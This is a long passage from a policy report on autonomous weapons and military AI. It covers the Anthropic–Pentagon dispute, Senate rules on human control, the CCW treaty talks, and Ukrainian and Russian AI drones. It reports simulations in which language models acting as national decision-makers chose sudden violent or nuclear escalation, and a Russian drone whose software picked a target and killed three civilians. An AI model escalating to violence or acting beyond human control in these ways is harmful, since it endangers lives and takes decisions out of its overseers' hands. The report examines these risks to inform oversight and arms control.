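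Companies may also choose what they sell. Anthropic's restrictions were hardly a veto, since the Pentagon knew about them when it signed and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also could not have stopped anything during a battle, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor turn it off.

Finally, a supplier's refusal does not depend on the officials who want the weapon. The Pentagon can waive its own senior reviews in an emergency, and hurried testers can miss a fault. If an outside engineer who knows the model declines to sell it for a particular use, no one in the department can waive that check.

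### Where the two arguments meet

At the appeals hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He saw this unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic, which saw it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's knowledge of its product's faults justifies its limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the product. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Lawmakers have a better claim than a company to decide for everyone whether the law should change, although the company may still decline the work. Even on weapons, Anthropic knows the model but not the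 rest of the system, and the Pentagon's testers may learn things about how the two work together that Anthropic cannot.

The argument for leaving these limits to elected government is strongest when the military has no good alternative supplier. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put models on classified networks, and replacing a program that planners use every day takes time, so its refusal had more force than its contract alone would suggest. That is a good reason to have several suppliers and to settle the terms before troops depend on the software. It doesn't justify the ban Hegseth first announced, which would have barred contractors from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military. A government order also can't make an unreliable model reliable, so someone still has to test whether Anthropic's warning is correct.

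### What Congress might require

Legislated limits avoid the objection that nobody elected the people who set them. The US Constitution makes the President commander in chief but gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Presidents and Congress have long disagreed about how far such rules may govern the conduct of a war, but Congress's authority is clearer when it sets conditions on the weapons it pays for.

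On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would write the Directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with its review process. Weapons would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a principle that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The systems the bill covers would also need:

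- supervision by human operators, who can intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would create a register of failures and near misses. It would completely ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using AI to choose the weapon's targets.

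NOTUS points out that the text doesn't say what human judgment would look like. The list is more useful than that phrase, because an inspector can check whether a weapon keeps records, and a court could use those records. The supervision rule might be the most demanding part. Taken literally, it would rule out a loitering munition that loses contact with its crew after launch, which the Directive allows. The committee may not intend that, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The review process currently includes a waiver for urgent military need, so a law that copied the whole process would copy the waiver too.

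The bill makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so Congress would also have to pay for the testing it requires.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. His concern is a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but it hardly applies to the nuclear ban or a duty to keep records. Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of the Directive, thinks Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force.

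None of this was law by late November, when negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The House committee's weaker version would require the Pentagon to update the Directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave more of the detail to the department.

If the Senate's rules pass, they will change what suppliers agreed to when they accepted "any lawful use". A company that accepted that term cannot object to an autonomous weapon that the law permits, but the Pentagon could not cite it to demand a use that Congress had forbidden. Supporters of the rules may get another chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the Armed Services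 Committee from January, though President Trump could veto any resulting bill.

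## International rules under negotiation

Any rule Congress writes will bind only American forces. A treaty could bind some of their opponents too, and states have been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 parties choose which of its protocols to accept, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. One state can therefore stop the other 127 from negotiating a protocol in this forum, even a protocol it never intends to join. It can also threaten to object unless the others change the text. But the rule also keeps the large military powers in the talks, because the others cannot outvote them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the group's arms specialists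 accusing some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress.

### From principles to elements

The CCW's parties set up the group of governmental experts at their 2016 Review Conference. In its eleven guiding principles of 2019, the group affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for them, and that forces should operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control. In 2023 the group added that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

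Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that opposed a treaty could take part without committing to one. Over the next three years the group held 30 days of formal meetings on a draft maintained by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

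Much of the bargaining took place in the last two days of the talks. On 3 September 2026, the chair told delegates that he had removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. The next evening, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight but officially end on the scheduled date. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the talks ended early on 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

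### What the experts agreed

The elements begin by describing a lethal autonomous weapon, which the December 2025 draft, published by the CCW GGE on LAWS, described as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record, before the group adopted the final wording, that the wording applies to a system based on what it can do, not what it was designed for. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its maker advertised it as operator-controlled. The Pentagon's Directive, by contrast, relies partly on intended use.

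The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as one formation. A munition sent to find any launcher in a valley doesn't qualify, because the software selects which launchers to attack. The exception is close to the distinction the United States draws between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

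The elements affirm that human control and judgment are needed to uphold the law in armed conflict, and list measures for exercising them. Italy's delegate said that humans may exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. "Indirectly" could cover an officer who set the search area three hours before the strike.

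The provisions on risk cover the whole life of a weapon. The chair said they are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Norway mentioned measures against bias. The elements also include legal reviews, which Turkey said each state would carry out according to its own obligations.

The December draft's accountability provisions required states to keep the weapons under a responsible chain of human command, give operators controls they could understand, and investigate incidents that might involve violations. The chain of command was still in the text of 3 September, when Armenia welcomed it. A week later, none of the delegations that listed what the text had lost mentioned the chain of command. The ICRC confirmed that the final report rules out transferring accountability for decisions to a machine.

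Those lists of losses were long, though:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, as delegates described it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | No such ban |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed |
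| Changes to the mission | The system may not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | No requirement of human authorisation |
| Modified weapons | States review changes that significantly affect targeting | No review after modification |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Kept |

The rule on mission changes seems to have been dropped in the last few hours of the talks. Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, and Norway and France later listed the subject as missing.

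Several delegations also regretted losing the words "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability". Ireland found them in the version of 5 June, but they do not appear in the December text, so Brazil was not quite right to say that every earlier version of the draft had contained them. The loss of traceability matters most for accountability. A court trying the captain who launched four munitions would want to know which software they carried and what it detected.

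Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, and says the final version narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair and Brazil described the wording on control as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably wider than humanitarian law alone because human rights law continues to apply during war.

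The ICRC called the result "a missed opportunity" because it mostly restates general rules instead of guiding those who develop and use the weapons. Before the final week, the July draft already left out the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC complained about both omissions in August.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

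According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 made up 55 per cent of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference open formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Campaigners had wanted a one-year negotiating mandate.

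The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. This goes further than its old mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and the states that objected to "negotiate" can object again then.

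Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that many of the discussions had excluded observers.

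### The vote in New York

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and a resolution can pass by majority, without consensus. In resolution 80/57, from its 2025 session, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Another Anews article reports that, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed that call.

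An impressive 163 states supported the resolution, but such resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote to negotiate "an instrument" while hoping for a voluntary one. This may partly explain why only about 100 states asked for binding rules in Geneva, though the UN also has more members than the CCW has parties.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly. Panama has pointed to another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy states would be enough to call the conference, but they would still need agreement once it met.

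States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, after talks there had disappointed the bans' supporters. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument on autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most capable of building them. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also opposed moving the talks elsewhere. Yet the mine ban changed the practice of the many states that joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might also change the practice of countries that buy them rather than build them.

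### What governments want

The United States praised the experts' work on the definition and on human judgment, but wanted more time. It asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, none of which would commit it to a treaty.

Russia's delegate was blunter, saying he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. According to the Guardian's account, relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Russia dragged out the talks during the November conference to prevent stricter limits.

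China said the least of the major powers. It supports the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, without committing itself to support or oppose a ban. Israel stressed that the elements do not prejudge the form they will take and said it was ready to continue talks. Turkey went further, insisting that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

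Ukraine's position matters because its army is testing much of this technology in combat. LB.ua counts Ukraine among the states that supported or would allow a protocol, but quotes no Ukrainian official saying so.

Most of the treaty's supporters accept that the September text is weak and want to repair it in negotiations. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the last round had left open. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, called for negotiations on the basis of the elements. The ICRC's delegate said that the group's old mandate was finished.

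France preferred to negotiate but was willing to accept a mandate that could win consensus. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. These states are easier to persuade than Russia, which may explain why "develop" was acceptable when "negotiate" was not.

### Is existing law enough?

In March 2026 the expert group's chair summed up the dispute for Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint. Opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. Others say new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

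Existing law covers the clearest cases, such as a captain who targets grain lorries to starve a town, and it requires precautions whatever technology is used. A badly drafted treaty could do harm if a state later argued that any duty the treaty left out did not apply to autonomous weapons.

But states are not all bound by the same existing law, so two governments that say existing law is enough may mean different rules. Turkey said it read every "must" in the elements as reflecting only each state's own obligations, and pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined it either.

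Brazil considers the deleted ban on unpredictable weapons part of humanitarian law already. If Brazil is right, governments that trust existing law had little reason to refuse to repeat it in the draft. Those governments could reply that the ban added a new requirement. Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as it requires, but it does not say that the user must be able to anticipate those effects. Requiring this would most restrict software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

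The United States itself told the meeting that the group needed to explain in more detail how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It asked for a mandate of several years, which suggests that the answers are not obvious. This supports the case for more guidance but does not prove that the guidance must be binding. UNIDIR, for example, has prepared a field manual with realistic scenarios and legal questions, which it previewed at the March session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Lawyers can use a manual immediately, but governments can ignore answers they dislike.

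The other claim, that the law doesn't define how much control is necessary, is largely correct. No rule specifies whether a munition may search a populated valley for thirty minutes or three hours. Russia, which wants to leave the forms of control to each state, accepts this gap and treats it as an advantage. But the September elements don't set a figure either.

The case for new rules is stronger where existing law does not set out procedures. A treaty could require a person to authorise any change to a weapon's targets, or require a new legal review after an update. Neither rule needs a precise theory of human control, and both would add to what many states now accept as law. The experts dropped both, along with other provisions.

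### Checking what the software does

Suppose a treaty bans weapons that choose their own human targets. An inspector visits a depot and finds 500 drones with cameras and small warheads. One version of their software follows a vehicle that a pilot has marked, and another searches for people and attacks them. The drones look identical with either version installed, and a soldier could install the second version an hour after the inspector left.

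An inspector would therefore learn little from counting the drones and more from examining the code, but governments have reasons to refuse access to it. Turkey has already stated that nothing in the elements requires it to share source code or training data. Governments have commercial secrets to protect, and an enemy who knew how a seeker recognises launchers could disguise lorries as launchers.

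A state could instead give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors could later check whether a drone carried the same version without reading the software itself. A match would prove that the software was the declared version, but not that it behaved lawfully, and inspectors would learn nothing about drones that the state kept hidden.

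Records made during an attack are more promising. A weapon could log when a person marked the target and when the software began its approach, and the state could lodge digital fingerprints of the logs with a neutral body so that nobody could rewrite them unnoticed. But the state would still control the originals, and the weapon might be destroyed along with its log. Traceability would have been the natural starting point for such a scheme.

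In wartime, the enemy would do much of the checking, by recovering wrecks and examining their software. But outsiders may not accept the findings. Ukraine's claim about Russia's V2U drone, for example, remains unresolved.

Limits on a weapon's design and area of operation are easier to check than human control. Investigators can tell from a wreck whether a munition had a self-destruct mechanism, and from the pattern of strikes whether it left its permitted area, but they can rarely tell from either whether a person chose the target. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposes would help states understand each other's procedures, but a government that was breaking the rules would leave out the relevant ones.

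Weak verification does not by itself rule out a treaty. The CCW has no inspectorate for its ban on blinding lasers, and humanitarian law has never depended on one. But weak verification does make a military power more reluctant to give up an advantage, because its opponent could secretly regain the same advantage with a software update.

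## How faster fighting shortens the time for human decisions

A military power that signed a treaty on autonomous weapons might fear becoming slower than an opponent who cheated. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 already gives speed as a reason why forces may need completely autonomous systems. The argument from speed has four steps:

1. Software can find a target, choose it and fire sooner than a person can approve the attack.
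2. The side that acts sooner wins.
3. Rivals will therefore let software decide.
4. An army that keeps human approval will lose to them, so it must give approval up.

Some American writers use "hyperwar" for fighting too fast for people to control, and Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", according to CNAS (2021). The think tank warned that handing operations to machines would endanger international stability even if competition made it seem necessary.

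Computing is only part of an attack, so replacing a person with faster software may shorten the attack very little. For example, if a drone needs 20 minutes to reach a lorry and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve the strike, automating the approval saves at most 30 seconds, and it saves nothing if the officer decides while the drone is in the air.

Acting sooner helps only if the target is the right one, and there is little direct evidence on how often speed decides a battle. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones. They had to change the game's rules and combat statistics, so any result depends partly on their assumptions about the vehicles.

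Rivals are at least partly automating their weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that the systems run on cheap computers, one of which costs about $100. Jamming is a motive for automation as well as speed, and UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* names it as one of the main drivers of autonomy in Ukraine. In Washington, "speed" can also mean the pace of government AI adoption that NSPM-11 calls for, as it does in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Faster adoption doesn't necessarily shorten decisions in combat, since an army could buy AI quickly and still give its officers an hour to decide.

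Even if its rivals automate, an army can speed up almost everything else and still leave the decision to strike to a person. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described such a system for shooting down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia uses. The operator selects a target and orders the strike, and the interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and locks on. Fedorov said that 95 per cent of the process is automatic and that the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. A minister has reasons to advertise such a system, and it's unclear how anyone measured the 95 per cent, but the design shows that fast interception is compatible with human target selection.

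### Seconds, hours and days

An engagement between one weapon and one target can last seconds. A targeting cycle may take hours or days, or only minutes if the target is a launcher about to drive away. Political leaders deciding whether to widen a war often have days, unless they believe nuclear missiles are on the way.

The argument that fighting moves too fast for human decisions is strongest for individual engagements, but people tend to apply it to other decisions too. Even if a ship's gun must fire within seconds, a headquarters need not choose the next day's targets that quickly. Software can shorten a targeting cycle by sorting video or matching weapons to targets, without reducing the time for approval.

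*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to develop AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that governments might hand decisions about nuclear launches to AI. Several states have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but the paper argues that some nuclear powers might not keep to such a limit. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that weaker states might be tempted to automate theirs if they were losing ground. It also acknowledges that AI might decide more rationally than people do. Even so, a leader with only minutes to decide could gain time in other ways, for example by protecting some missiles well enough to survive a first strike.

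### The seconds left for a person

For a defender under attack, simple arithmetic gives the time available:

**time for a decision = detection distance ÷ speed − interceptor's flight time − system delay**

A missile flying at 800 metres a second arrives 25 seconds after a radar detects it at 20 kilometres. If the system's own delay and the interceptor's flight take 15 seconds, the crew have 10 seconds to decide. If they take the same 15 seconds against a drone detected at 5 kilometres and flying at 50 metres a second, the crew have 85 seconds.

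But drones are getting faster. The table adds three rows for the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. The top speeds come from CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*, while the detection distances and the 15 seconds are assumptions.

| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Arrives in | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 800 m/s | 20 km | 25 s | 10 s |
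| Slow drone, close to the Geran-2 | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s | 85 s |
| Geran-3 | 92 m/s | 5 km | 55 s | 40 s |
| Geran-5 | 167 m/s | 5 km | 30 s | 15 s |
| Geran-5, with earlier warning | 167 m/s | 20 km | 120 s | 105 s |

Faster drones can take away most of the time a ship's crew has to decide, but earlier warning can more than restore it. Better radar does not always provide that warning, because radar cannot detect much beyond the horizon. However powerful it is, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until the missile is roughly 28 kilometres away. An aircraft or a second ship further out could detect it sooner.

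The formula gives the best case for the crew because it assumes that they notice the threat at once and need only one shot. If they reserve another 15 seconds for a second shot, they still have 70 seconds to decide against the slow drone, but against the missile even an instant decision would come five seconds too late.

Ukraine's air force says it intercepts about 60 per cent of Geran-5 drones, compared with 95 per cent of other types, according to CNA. The Geran-5's speed makes it harder to stop, but CNA also mentions its resistance to jamming, and the figures do not show that any drone got through because an officer was slow to approve a shot. Ukraine has responded partly by sending up fighter jets, whose pilots shoot the drones down themselves.

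### Why missile defence is a special case

Navies automated their last line of missile defence because ten seconds may be too short for a sailor to read a screen and understand it. Mistakes are also less likely than in most attacks, because almost nothing civilian flies towards a warship at 800 metres a second. An airliner cruises at around 250 metres a second, so a gun that fires only at objects faster than 400 would not fire at one. The same speed limit would not work against a Geran-5, which is slower than an airliner.

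A lorry on a road, by contrast, will not hit anyone within 25 seconds. It looks like many other lorries, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. By waiting, the attacker may lose an opportunity, but seldom a ship and its crew. Suppose a rocket launcher needs six minutes to pack up and leave after firing, and the nearest drone is four minutes away. The commander has two minutes to decide without losing the target, which is short but long enough to look through a second camera.

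Some fights on land do last only seconds. When two tanks meet at a crossroads, the crew that fires first is likely to survive, and soldiers in a building may have even less time. The argument from speed is much stronger here than for the lorry. But friendly troops, civilians and people trying to surrender may also be close by, so the success of automatic guns at sea is weak evidence of how software would perform in these fights.

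### Jamming cuts the link at any speed

In Ukraine, jamming may prevent a drone pilot from finishing an attack even when the pilot has plenty of time. A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the signals between pilot and drone. It can protect a lorry parked for an hour just as effectively as a moving one, and a quicker pilot would still lose the link.

Many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock, which keeps them on a target the pilot has marked if the link to the pilot fails in the last seconds. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls it quite useful in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The lock helps even without jamming, because a drone using a Starlink terminal can lose its connection to the satellites when it turns sharply or dives.

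A pilot known as Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Trench Art, a military news site, reports that short-range drones began getting this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

A drone can lose its lock on a target. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both had trouble getting drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot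 can watch and steer until impact, within the cable's range. An army can therefore sometimes overcome jamming while keeping a human in control.

### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

Zhluktenko says people still play a significant part in every system now deployed, especially in choosing the target. Published accounts of two drones from the American company Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, make that claim harder to assess.

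The Hornet, the longer-range of the two, attacks Russian supply vehicles. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, citing the German newspaper BILD, says that the software highlights objects and an operator then approves selected targets. That would make the Hornet semi-autonomous. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that a weapons expert told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto Russian targets as they find them. If no operator approves those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. Both descriptions could be true if an operator approves targets while the drone's link works and the drone searches alone when it doesn't, but neither report describes this. Modern Ghana's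 *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that the precise role of AI is very difficult to know.

It is also unclear whether a person always chooses the target for the smaller Bumblebee. A source told Janes, a defence publisher, that the drone's AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from" and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it can work with or without a pilot. The two accounts are consistent if "without a pilot" refers only to the flight after a person has marked the target.

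Russia seems to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. An experimental AI system had guided the drone entirely, according to a New York Times investigation that Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

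The Insider, a Russian investigative site, reports from the same investigation that operators sent the drone towards that particular petrol station and the software chose a target in the final stretch of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target. "Fully autonomous" may therefore be too strong. If the operators had already decided to attack the tanks at that station, the software only found the aim point, but if it could attack any tank it recognised nearby, it selected the target. The finding rests on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. This is better evidence than exists for Libya in 2020, but wreckage may not show what the operators intended. In either case, people chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city,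 and human selection did not protect the three people who died.

By December, Russian drones were striking Kyiv "at random", Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Ukraine jams both satellite navigation and radio control over the city, so only drones that guide themselves get through. When jamming prevents the drones from identifying their target, some keep searching until they run out of fuel, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, citing Beskrestnov.

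In OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says that Russian target recognition produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement. He says some of the Russian drones are fully autonomous, while others combine remote and automatic control.

### Could automated forces start a war by accident?

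Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes a step it considers limited but the other treats as a serious attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems would escalate in this way before people could stop them. The term recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

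Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed, uncrewed boats, and each has set its boats to return fire within two seconds. One boat mistakes a floating log for an attacker and shoots at it. Some rounds land near one of the other navy's boats, which fires back, and more boats join in to defend their neighbours. Within a minute both navies have lost several boats, although every boat except the first did what its commanders had set it to do.

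If one of the navies had required a person to approve return fire, that person could have waited, and the exchange might have ended after a boat or two were lost. Slower approval can therefore be an advantage in a crisis, even if the other side doesn't adopt it. But it could also be a disaster if the first shots began a real attack.

The best-known experiment is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by RAND, an American research institute. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is worrying because a side trying to look determined may give up its chance to stop. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

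This was a single wargame, and RAND called its report exploratory and recommended running more scenarios. One game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. To test whether human forces would have avoided escalation in the same situation, other players would have to repeat the scenario without autonomous systems.

In newer experiments, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for eight invented countries, while another model simulated the consequences. The models' choices ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some escalation, sometimes sudden and hard to predict, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.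 *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions, and cites other work in which models often responded more aggressively than people.

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently. The tested models were also choosing national policy, which does not have to be decided in two seconds. The experiment is a reason to distrust their judgement in a crisis, but it is weak evidence about guns and drones that follow narrower rules.

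### Ways to keep time for a decision

Commanders can authorise some attacks in advance. A captain entering dangerous waters might allow the ship's guns to fire automatically for the next hour at anything approaching faster than 400 metres a second. The guns then react at machine speed, but a person has still made the decision to fire. This works because the facts behind that decision are unlikely to change within the hour. Advance authorisation works badly for the boats in the strait, whose commanders had also used it. Those commanders could have limited automatic fire to incoming missiles, since destroying a missile protects the boat without killing anyone on the other side, and required approval before any boat shot at another.

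A forced pause is another option. After the first exchange of fire, the boats could stop shooting at other vessels and withdraw until an officer renewed their permission. Stock exchanges automatically halt all trading for a similar purpose, but a navy can halt only its own boats. An enemy who knew about the pause might attack during it, so the boats would need to keep their missile defences on.

Rivals could agree to pause together. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. A similar agreement could set minimum distances between uncrewed vessels and provide a direct line between commanders. Promises about software are harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical arms control agreement between two states that each rely on their own AI model to help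 make decisions, and notes that there is no way yet to verify that such a model won't cause catastrophic escalation.

Both navies can measure the distance between their boats. If the boats must stay 10 kilometres apart, one approaching at 20 metres a second would take more than eight minutes to reach the other, which gives the officers time to call each other. A missile would cover the same distance in about 12 seconds.

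## How larger numbers of weapons and targets strain human control

Eight minutes is enough time for two officers to call each other about one approaching boat. If thirty boats approach together and an officer has to judge each of them, the officer has 16 seconds per boat in the same eight minutes.

Two ratios describe this strain. *Weapons per operator* is how many weapons one person supervises at once. *Targets per reviewer* is how many proposed targets each person must check in a given period. Either can be high while the other is low. A force that gives every drone its own pilot may still have analysts approving hundreds of targets a day. One officer may also release fifty munitions against a single air defence site that a large staff has studied for months.

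### From one pilot per drone to one person per group

A Ukrainian drone strike usually takes three to six people for one drone. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops were using software from a local company, Swarmer, that let a crew of three run a three-drone attack that would otherwise have needed nine people. The crew set the target area, and the drones worked out their routes and when each would drop its bombs. The attack still needed one person per drone and used far fewer drones than the hundreds people tend to imagine in a swarm.

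Researchers on robotics call the number of vehicles one person can handle *fan-out*. A common formula is:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it each time it needs attention. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for four and a half minutes, one operator can in theory run ten drones.

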